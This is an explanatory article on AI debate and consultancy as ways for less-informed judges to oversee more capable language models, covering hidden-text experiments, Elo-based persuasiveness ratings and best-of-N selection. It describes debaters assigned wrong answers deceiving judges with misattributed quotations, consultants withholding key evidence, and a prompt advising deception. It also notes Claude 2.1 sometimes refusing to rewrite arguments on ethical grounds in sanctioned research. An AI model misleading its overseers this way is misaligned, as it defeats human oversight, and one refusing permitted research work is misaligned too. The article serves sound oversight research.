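# Does making AI debaters more persuasive help judges find the truth?

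## Debate, consultancy and the hidden-text test

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge, either a person or another model, reads the transcript and picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training AI systems on such debates and rewarding the winner. This training makes debaters more persuasive, but that may only make judges more convinced, not more often right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive.

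### Answers that the judge cannot check

Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer, even if they could not have produced it. Irving and colleagues were worried about tasks where a person reads the answer and the explanation and still misses the flaw. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

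Julian Michael, a lead author on that work, asks in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" His example in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* is a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, whose reader doesn't understand the science well enough to correct it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman gave the aim as using language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) starts from the observation that AI tasks are outgrowing people's capacity to evaluate them.

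Irving and colleagues proposed having a second system look for the flaws. A claimed flaw can be bogus, so the first system gets to answer, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can settle. In their example, two agents disagree about where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport and never heard of the expedited service, but only has to follow this one chain of objections to its end rather than survey everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

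All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They wrote that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, honest argument is the winning strategy, and extra skill on both sides should expose more lies than it protects, but otherwise extra skill may just produce better liars. They also gave reasons to doubt the claim. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long might never come down to a step that the judge understands.

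Irving and colleagues kept their own experiment deliberately small. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Importantly, the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

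### The test with a hidden story

A method meant for questions whose answers nobody can check is hard to test, because scoring it requires known answers. Researchers therefore use a design called sandwiching. They choose questions that experts can answer, give the judge less to go on than the experts have, and measure how far the method raises the judge towards the experts' level. Irving and colleagues had suggested creating this gap simply by showing the debaters something the judge cannot see. The debaters' extra information then stands in for better reasoning. In the standard version of the test, the hidden text is a short story.

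Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, the dataset that supplies the stories and questions. They paid writers to read a whole text and write multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. Some annotators then had only 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim or search for a keyword, while others could read for as long as they liked. The HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions, contains those that most of the hurried annotators got wrong but careful readers could answer. The careful readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, called the "best distractor".

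Khan and colleagues used HARD questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. The stories' median length is about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so human judges were unlikely to have read them. The researchers kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and they cut the four options to the correct answer and the best distractor.

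One of these questions is about who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both options describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour and say that she goes on a hike with him. In the correct option, they prospect for radioactivity, find none and have lunch, while in the distractor he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Eddie does explain isotopes to Teena at some length, but over dinner after the hike, so a debater can quote real passages in support of either answer.

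Each debater receives the story, the question and an assigned answer, in prompts that are otherwise nearly identical and do not mention which answer is correct. The original proposal instead let debaters choose their own answers, and even agree. Over three rounds, the prompts ask for an opening statement, a critique of the opponent and then a rebuttal. The debaters write simultaneously in each round, so they see only the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. No argument may exceed 150 words, which caps the transcript at 900. The judge, who has never seen the story, then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they judge each debate twice, with the order swapped.

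Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For debate, Khan and colleagues measured it in matches between two copies of the same debater, so that neither answer had a stronger advocate.

The judge cannot open the story, and so depends heavily on what the debaters quote from it. Debaters put quotations between tags, and a simple program compares each one with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The program marks exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out. Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the free argument.

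The program checks only whether quoted words appear in the story, so a skilled debater can use a verified quotation to support a wrong answer. In one debate about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier, the debater with the wrong answer quoted a line about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists and attributed it to Paul. The program verified the line because it is in the story, but the speaker is the narrator. The debater with the right answer objected but kept repeating a quotation that did not show who was speaking, and the human judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

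### Consultancy and the baselines

To find out whether an opponent adds anything, researchers need to run the same test without one. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison and called it consultancy. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge may ask it questions. In Khan and colleagues' version, consultancy also lasts three rounds, and the consultant gets 300 words per round so the judge sees as much text as in a debate. In some of their trials with human judges, a language model asked the questions and the judge only read the exchange.

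Judge accuracy in consultancy is the average of accuracy when consultants argue for the correct answer and accuracy when they argue for the incorrect one. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person consults one expert system with no guarantee that it is telling the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to ordinary use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. However, a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, while a deployed model may be right far more often, so a poor score in consultancy does not translate directly into an error rate for chatbot users.

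This is hard for the judge because nobody else will bring up the contrary evidence. In one question, the judge had to decide why no one in town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is an interstellar visitor, and several passages in the story would show it. The consultant had to argue that Gorka was living under a false name, and quoted only townspeople who had never heard of him. When the judge raised the possibility of an interstellar visitor, the consultant replied with more of the same quotations, and the judge settled on the false name, again with 55% confidence.

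One reference point for the scores is the naive baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when given only the question and the two answers. It should be near 50%; a much higher figure would suggest that the judge already knows the story or that the wording gives the answer away. Khan and colleagues measured 48% for language-model judges and 60% for people, but the people's baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions, so comparison with their other human scores is a little rough. Skipping this measurement is risky because high accuracy after a debate may only reflect what the judge believed before it, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* stresses.

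At the other extreme, a language model judge with access to the text scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the text. They relied instead on the 89% that Pang and colleagues had found for human readers on HARD questions, and treated it as a lower bound because they had filtered their own questions more strictly.

### The evidence before 2024

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the correct and the incorrect answer to QuALITY questions and to pick short extracts in support. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the passage to choose an answer. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts, and some also saw both the extracts and the arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the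 extracts without the arguments.

One obvious possible explanation was the lack of replies, since the writers had worked independently and neither addressed the weaknesses in the other's argument. The follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each side and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. In the condition with only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the arguments helped.

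Judges in both studies could skim the story, so they depended on the debaters less than a judge in the hidden-text setting does. They also read fixed texts and could not question anyone. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions after each round and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. All the judges were human. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team, and in other sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, acted as debater or consultant.

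| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |

When the debaters and consultants were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04), and the debates were 68% as long. This was the first good evidence that an opponent helps a judge on a realistic task.

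Michael and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with experienced human debaters. Judges' accuracy was six points higher with the humans in debate and six points lower in consultancy. The researchers took this as a sign that skill helps the judge in debate and harms the judge in consultancy. This interpretation is much less certain than the ten-point result, because neither six-point difference is statistically significant. The four conditions are also not a clean comparison, since the researchers added consultancy and the GPT-4 sessions partway through data collection and the pool of debaters changed over those months.

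GPT-4 was also weak in unusual ways as a debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated quotations, and lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant had the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it had the right one. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. As Michael and colleagues suggest, some of the drop in consultancy may therefore reflect GPT-4's training to be honest and helpful. If so, we can learn little from it about the effect of a steady rise in skill.

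Michael and colleagues' study of the errors gives the idea some independent support. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a better consultant would presumably hide it more thoroughly. But as Michael and colleagues acknowledged, a dishonest debater would also improve with skill, and counting the honest debater's mistakes cannot show which of the two would improve faster.

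Bowman reported a further hint in 2023 from unfinished experiments at the AI company Anthropic. As researchers there optimised language models to win single-round debates, judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. They were also training the judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debaters. Separating the two effects requires testing debaters of different skill with the same judge, which is hard to arrange with people. Khan and colleagues used language models on both sides of the debate partly because this let them control the debaters' skill.

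## Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

To test whether more persuasive debaters help the judge, we need a way to measure persuasiveness. The measure cannot depend on the correct answers, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Anyone training debaters on such questions could reward them only for convincing the judge. Khan and colleagues therefore defined persuasiveness by the judge's choices alone, and used the answer key separately to measure how often the judge was right.

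### The win rate

A debater here means a language model together with its settings, so the same model with two different settings counts as two debaters. Two debaters, D1 and D2, debate a set of questions with two candidate answers each. D1 defends one answer to every question and D2 defends the other. D1's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks D1's answer, so calculating it doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. However, the answer key was used to choose the candidates, which were the correct option and the best distractor. A developer without a key would have to get two rival answers some other way.

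Some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose two debaters, D1 and D2, are equally good and the judge picks the correct answer in 76% of their debates. If D1 always defended the correct answer, it would win 76% of the debates and look much more persuasive than D2. Each pair therefore debates every question twice, swapping answers in between, and a debater's win rate is the average of the two results. In this example, D1 wins 76% of debates with the correct answer and 24% with the incorrect one, so its win rate is 50%. D1 counts as more persuasive than D2 only if its win rate is above 50%.

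When the debaters exchange answers, they have to hold a new debate, whereas showing the judge each debate in both orders reuses the same arguments.

Later work has kept the method with small changes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula and the same exchange of answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a judge that reports its confidence, so they counted a question as won by a debater when the judge's confidence in that debater averaged above 50% over the two debates.

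Researchers have to measure persuasiveness in matches between different debaters (cross-play), because a debater facing a copy of itself wins exactly half the time once the copies have swapped answers, however good it is. They measure judge accuracy in matches between two copies of the same debater (self-play). A consultant has no opponent, so Khan and colleagues measured its persuasiveness as the share of judgments in its favour, averaged over assignments to argue for the correct and the incorrect answer.

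### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes one pair of debaters. To place many debaters on one scale, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system first developed for chess. Each debater gets a number, E1 for D1 and E2 for D2, and the difference predicts the win rate:

win rate of D1 against D2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

When two debaters have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the predicted win rate is 50%. With a lead of 100 points it is 64%, with 200 points 76%, and with 400 points 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, to zero in its plain form. The debater in their main human experiment had a rating of 141 across their language-model judges, which predicts that it would beat plain Claude 2.1 in 69% of debates.

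The formula can also be reversed to calculate D1's lead from its win rate w, as 400 × log10(w/(1 − w)). In one published match, plain GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, won 44.6% of its debates against an assisted version of Claude 2.1. For each turn, the Claude debater drafted four arguments, kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive (best-of-4), and revised it after criticism from another model. Since 400 × log10(0.446/0.554) is about −38, this match alone puts GPT-4-Turbo 38 points below the Claude debater.

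Other matches connect the same two debaters indirectly and give a different answer:

- GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 won 53.4% against that Claude debater, a lead of 24 points.
- GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 won 56.6% against GPT-4-Turbo with critique only, a lead of 46 points.
- GPT-4-Turbo with critique only won 50.4% against plain GPT-4-Turbo, a lead of 3 points.

Adding the differences along this chain puts plain GPT-4-Turbo 25 points behind the Claude debater (24 − 46 − 3 = −25) instead of 38. No set of ratings can reproduce all four results exactly, so Khan and colleagues used a standard optimisation algorithm (BFGS) to find the ratings that minimise the sum of the squared differences between each pair's predicted and observed win rates.

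A difference of 13 points between the two routes could easily be due to chance. The 44.6% win rate comes from 582 debates, two on each of 291 questions. If the debates were independent, the margin of error on the win rate would be about four percentage points either way, which would put the rating gap between about 10 and 66 points. Khan and colleagues used bootstrapping to get intervals for the fitted ratings. They randomly resampled the data and refitted the ratings 1,000 times, then looked at how much the ratings varied.

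A single rating scale can predict who wins only if debaters' styles don't beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The published results look reasonably consistent, even between debaters with very different ratings. Claude 2.1 with critique won 86.5% of the time against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, which implies a gap of 323 points. Adding up the gaps from a chain of four other matches linking the two debaters gives about 290.

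Researchers often update Elo ratings after each match, which makes the ratings depend on the order of the matches. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, identify unstable rankings as a problem in rating language models with Elo, and they replace the repeated updates with a single fit to the results. A single fit suits debaters that do not learn between matches, like those of 2024. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also fitted all results together, but they chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely instead of minimising squared error. They had only 512 cross-play pairings and found that this method worked better with few games.

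Khan and colleagues also calculated ratings with TrueSkill, a Bayesian system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.991 over all judges and ranked the debaters in the same order, so the choice of formula made little difference. Because both methods use the same judges' choices, however, their agreement cannot show that good arguments persuaded the judges.

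Anything that sways the judge raises a debater's rating, including the length of its arguments. In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with the word count. They therefore set a word limit in the main experiment, where they also rejected arguments under 70 words when they could.

Ratings also depend on who the judge is. GPT-4-Turbo judged the main tournament, and afterwards Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. The changes can be large:

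| Match | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: Claude 2.1 | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and critique | 44.6% (38 points behind) | 47.6% (17 behind) | 47.3% (19 behind) |
| Claude 2.1 with critique against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.5% (323 points ahead) | 78.7% (227 ahead) | 70.5% (151 ahead) |

All three judges agree on the winner of both matches, but the gap in points is twice as large with one judge as with another, even though the arguments are the same. A gap is therefore meaningful only for a given judge, and ratings from different papers are not comparable. Two debaters 139 points apart with language-model judges gave very similar results with human judges, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

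### Choosing which debaters meet

Khan and colleagues made the main tournament's 20 debaters from four language models by varying how much selection and revision the arguments went through. Pairing every debater with every other would take 190 pairings. With 291 questions and two debates per question, that would be 110,580 debates of three rounds each. The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters.

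Khan and colleagues instead used a Swiss-style tournament, a format common in chess. Smaller preliminary tournaments provided a provisional ranking, and each debater met a close neighbour in it. In each pairing, the debater with the higher win rate over both assignments got a point. Each new round re-ranked the debaters by points and paired neighbours that had not yet met. The rule of thumb for 20 debaters is five rounds, but they stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would not have added enough to justify running it. Four rounds of ten pairings make 40 pairings, or 23,280 debates, about a fifth of the full number.

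Each debate also provides more information about the rating gap when the debaters are closely matched. Near a win rate of 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, but near 86.5% it corresponds to about 15, so the same small error distorts the gap about twice as much. A few lopsided matches are still useful because they put weak and strong debaters on the same scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won its first two matches against weaker versions of the same model, then faced GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 in the third round. It won 18.1% of those debates, which implies a gap of about 262 rating points.

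The provisional ranking was wrong in places. Khan and colleagues had assumed that every version of GPT-4-Turbo would beat every version of Claude, but some results contradicted this, including the 44.6% win rate in the match between the seventh and eighth seeds. Such errors do limited harm because the provisional ranking only affects which debaters face each other, and the final ratings come from the win rates.

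Studies with fewer debaters can run every match. Arnesen and colleagues ran a full round robin between successive versions of the debater they were training, then converted each rating into the chance of beating an average debater, which is easier to read than points. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also uses a full round robin, with each debater arguing both positions.

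### The correct-side advantage

The rating described so far is the aggregate rating. It combines a debater's results with correct and incorrect answers, and it needs no answer key. To find out whether the truth is easier to defend, Khan and colleagues brought in the key and rated each debater as if it were two players, one that always has the correct answer and one that always has the incorrect answer. Write C1 for D1's rating with correct answers and I2 for D2's rating with incorrect ones. Then:

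win rate of D1 (correct) against D2 (incorrect) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400))

Each of the 40 pairings gives two win rates, one for each way of assigning the answers, so the fit uses 80 win rates. The correct-side advantage, C − I, is a debater's rating when arguing for the correct answer minus its rating when arguing for the incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, so their five debaters became ten players.

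No debater met itself in the tournament, so the fit has to estimate each debater's advantage from its matches with others. The two win rates from a single pairing determine only the sum of the two debaters' advantages. When three debaters have all met each other, their matches give three such sums, which are enough to work out each advantage.

The formula then gives a prediction for self-play. When a debater meets its own copy, both sides have the same pair of ratings, and the judge is right exactly when the copy with the correct answer wins. Replacing C1 and I2 with that debater's own C and I gives:

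judge accuracy in self-play = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

An advantage of zero means 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. An advantage of 100 points means 64%, and 200 points means about 76%.

A debater's judge accuracy follows almost by definition from its correct-side advantage. The prediction can still fail, because a debate between two copies of a debater may go differently from one between two different debaters, and because the ratings treat a debater as equally good on every question, an assumption Khan and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured accuracy directly, on 400 questions that were not among the 291 in the tournament, so the measured accuracy is a real check on the ratings. But because the two measures are so closely linked, a rise in both is close to a single finding on two sets of questions and should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

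The aggregate rating is another matter, because nothing in the formulas connects it to accuracy. Four invented debaters show this:

| Debater | Rating with correct answers | Rating with incorrect answers | Win rate against W | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| X | 150 | −150 | 50% | 85% |
| Y | 150 | 50 | 63% | 64% |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 57% | 50% |

W and X are equally persuasive on average. When they debate each other, X wins 76% of the debates in which it has the correct answer and 24% of those in which it has the wrong one, an average of 50%. Yet a judge is right 85% of the time when X debates a copy of itself, and only 64% of the time when W does, because X becomes much less persuasive than W does when it argues for the wrong answer instead of the correct one.

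Y is W improved by 100 points at defending both correct and incorrect answers. It beats W comfortably, but the judge learns no more from Y's debates with itself than from W's, since each copy's better arguments cancel the other's. Z is W improved only at defending incorrect answers. It also beats W, but its debates with itself leave the judge at 50%.

A more persuasive debater may therefore make the judge more accurate, less accurate, or neither. Khan and colleagues had to show by experiment that, as aggregate ratings rise, the correct rating rises faster than the incorrect one, so that the correct side's advantage grows. Irving and colleagues' idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie gives a reason to expect the truth to have an advantage, but an advantage that stayed the same size at every level of skill would not be enough.

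### Why the debaters were not tuned for accuracy

Khan and colleagues tried many prompts and settings for their debaters and kept the ones that raised the persuasiveness rating. Debate is meant to make the judge accurate, but one reason not to tune for accuracy directly is that doing so requires an answer key. A method that needs the key during development would be hard to use where there is none.

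The other reason is that accuracy is easy to raise in a useless way. Suppose W starts conceding to the judge whenever it has the incorrect answer. Judge accuracy in self-play would rise from 64% to 100%. But the judge would be no better at weighing arguments, and the method would fail if the debater didn't know the correct answer or was determined to win.

The rating moves in the opposite direction. Against the old W, the new version still wins 64% of the debates in which it has the correct answer, but gives up and loses when it has the wrong one. Its average win rate is 32%, which by itself implies a rating about 131 points below the old one's. Anyone choosing between the two versions by rating would reject the new one.

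The models in Khan and colleagues' experiments had been through RLHF, which tends to reward honesty, and they often conceded when assigned an incorrect answer, even when the prompt told them not to. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. The researchers also tried giving the debater with the incorrect answer its own prompt, with advice on how to deceive. Accuracy went up, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. They went back to using the same prompt for both sides, which also keeps differences in the debaters' behavior from giving the judge clues. Without an answer key, nobody would know which debater should get the deceptive prompt anyway.

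Tuning for accuracy can also miss a real improvement. Khan and colleagues noted that a stronger prompt might have the same average accuracy as a weaker one. This can happen when the better prompt helps both sides equally, as in the step from W to Y. The rating is higher for the stronger prompt, but tuning for it discourages concessions without eliminating them, so some of a debater's advantage on the correct side may still come from a reluctance to lie.

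## Making debaters more persuasive: best-of-N selection and critique

Khan and colleagues made the 20 debaters in their main tournament more persuasive without training any of them. They used extra computation on each argument during the debate, mostly by having the debater write it several times and keeping the version most likely to convince the judge.

### One round of best-of-N

In best-of-16, a debater writes 16 drafts of its argument for a single turn. Each draft begins with notes that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. The debater is prompted to use these notes to plan its argument, choose quotations and, in the second round, list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case. In a separate test of prompts, the notes clearly raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

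Selection is useful only if the drafts differ, so the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They used 0.4 for a single draft, 0.8 for up to 16 and 1.0 for 32.

The drafts also have to be similar in length, or selection would favor padded ones. The researchers set a target of 100 words in the prompt, with limits of 70 and 150, but models often miss such targets, and Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. They therefore used rejection sampling, generating three times as many drafts as they needed and discarding those of the wrong length. If too few were left, they added back rejected drafts and shortened any that were too long. Best-of-16 takes 48 drafts per argument, or 288 for a three-round debate between two such debaters.

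The quotation checker then marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and a preference model scores the drafts. The preference model is another language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the main experiments) and, like the judge, has no access to the story. It reads the question, both answers, the debate so far and the draft it is scoring. Because the debaters write simultaneously, the opponent's argument for the current round is not available, so the researchers inserted a dummy line in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

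The model is prompted to reply with a single letter, A or B, for the answer more likely to be correct. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the letter of the answer the debater is defending. A score of zero would mean certainty, and lower scores mean less confidence. If that letter is not among the five most likely tokens, the draft gets −100, which in practice rules it out. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the others.

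Khan and colleagues give an example from a story in which a man called Gorb tells the narrator, Corrigan, that he comes from another planet. The debater has to argue that Corrigan is sceptical of Gorb and does not see him as a hero. One draft quotes Corrigan's curt dismissal, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb," and scores −0.00015, which corresponds to a probability of 99.98%. Another quotes Corrigan as saying that he "wasn't buying it" but could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, and scores −0.0476, or 95.4%. The opposing debater could use the remark about Gorb's cleverness, which may be why the second draft scored lower.

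Both probabilities are very high, probably because the dummy opponent offers no argument. The scores are useful for ranking drafts, but they are poor estimates of the chance of winning the debate.

The dummy line also affects which arguments are selected. In the first round, the winning draft is the one that sounds best without a reply. In later rounds, the preference model's input includes the opponent's earlier arguments, so the model can reward a good rebuttal. But the input never includes the opponent's reply to the draft itself, so a bold claim that the opponent could easily refute may beat a more careful one.

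This problem hardly arises in consultancy, where the judge, like the preference model, reads the arguments without an opponent's reply. Best-of-16 may therefore work better for making consultants persuasive than for debaters, even though the number of drafts is the same.

### Critique and refinement

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the debater has already written. Critique-and-refinement tries to improve them:

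1. The debater writes an argument, or several if the method is combined with best-of-N, in which case the preference model picks one.
2. A critic, which is a language model with access to the story, writes several critiques of that argument. It might point out an unverified quotation, a passage that helps the opponent or a better passage that the debater missed.
3. A second preference model reads each critique with the transcript and answers yes or no to whether it would help the debater. The log probability of "yes" is the critique's score.
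4. The debater receives the critique with the highest score and rewrites the argument. With best-of-N, it writes N new versions, and the first preference model chooses among them.

The new version of an argument replaces the old one without any comparison between the two, so bad advice can make the argument worse. When critiques had five points, debaters tried to follow all of them and ignored the word limit, so the researchers allowed only two points per critique.

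Critiques also made debaters concede more often. When the assigned answer is wrong, a critic may ask for evidence that does not exist, and the debater then gives up. In response, the researchers repeated the assigned answer in the request for a rewrite and allowed the debater to ignore advice that would weaken its case. They also told the critic to suggest arguments that needed no quotation when the story offered no support. Debaters with the incorrect answer were more likely to mention the critique in their rewrite, which could have given them away, so the researchers rejected any rewrite containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused to rewrite an argument on ethical grounds, and the researchers then kept the original.

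Khan and colleagues compared the methods using equal numbers of calls to the models that write arguments and critiques. Best-of-4 with eight critiques takes 16 calls (four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites), as many as best-of-16. For the same number of calls, best-of-N alone produced more persuasive debaters than best-of-N with critiques.

Best-of-N selection sometimes beat critiques with fewer model calls. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8 won 57.3% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and eight critiques, using half as many calls. Critiques alone barely helped GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1 benefited more from critiques, but with best-of-4 and eight critiques it only matched its own best-of-8 version. The researchers concluded that writing a useful critique is harder for these models than recognising a good argument.

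However, part of the difference comes from the choice of judge. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge, and selection works less well when the two rate arguments differently. When Claude 2.1 judged the same debates, the win rate fell from 57.3% to 53.6%, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo it fell to 50.2%.

### How much the debaters improved

Several tournament matches were between versions of the same model, and these show how much extra drafts helped. The rating gaps below come from applying the Elo formula to each match separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

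| First debater | Second debater | First debater's win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, plain | 59.9% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-8 | 54.6% | 32 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
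| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% | 3 |

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's gains levelled off beyond N = 16, though in these matches the curve already looks flat from 8 drafts onwards. They suspect that the higher temperature used for 32 drafts made the arguments too varied, so we can't tell from this result whether 32 drafts at the lower temperature would have helped. No other model had a best-of-32 version, and Claude 2.1 was still improving between 8 and 16 drafts.

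The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 42.3% of its debates against Claude 2.1 with a single draft. The tournament's wide range of ratings therefore comes largely from differences between models, which differ in reading and reasoning as well as persuasiveness. Comparisons within one model better isolate the effect of persuasion pressure, but they cover a narrower range of ratings.

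### Learning from examples

The researchers also tried few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples for the model to imitate. The examples were debate transcripts that named the winner and the loser but left out the story. A small tournament compared four versions of Claude 2.1: plain, with 8 examples, with 32 examples, and with best-of-8. Eight examples raised the rating slightly, while 32 lowered it below the plain version's. Best-of-8 was rated far higher than both, so the researchers left few-shot debaters out of the main tournament.

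They also tried fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning debaters in Michael and colleagues' debates between people. The stories were too long for the version of the model they could train, so they cut each one to passages around the quotations the human debaters had used. This reduced the average length from about 7,000 tokens to 2,800.

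The fine-tuned model's rating was between those of ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0, a smaller improvement than the researchers had hoped for. They measured it on questions about short articles from the magazine *Slate* because the science-fiction stories were too long. The training may also have missed an important part of the task, finding evidence in a long text, because the shortened stories consisted of passages that a skilled person had already found useful. This was a test of imitation on a weak model, so it provides little evidence about what training a stronger model to win would achieve.

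### How far selection moves a debater

One way to describe the strength of best-of-N is by how much it changes the arguments a debater produces. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the arguments the debater produces with selection, the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

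For best-of-N, we can work this out without knowing anything about the arguments. Suppose that a given argument scores higher than a share u of all the drafts that the debater might write. Best-of-N selects it if it appears among the N drafts and the other N − 1 all score lower. This makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as it would be in a single draft. The average logarithm of this factor is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. Among selected arguments, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives:

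KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 0.6 nats per argument for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 (2.77 − 0.94), and 2.5 for N = 32.

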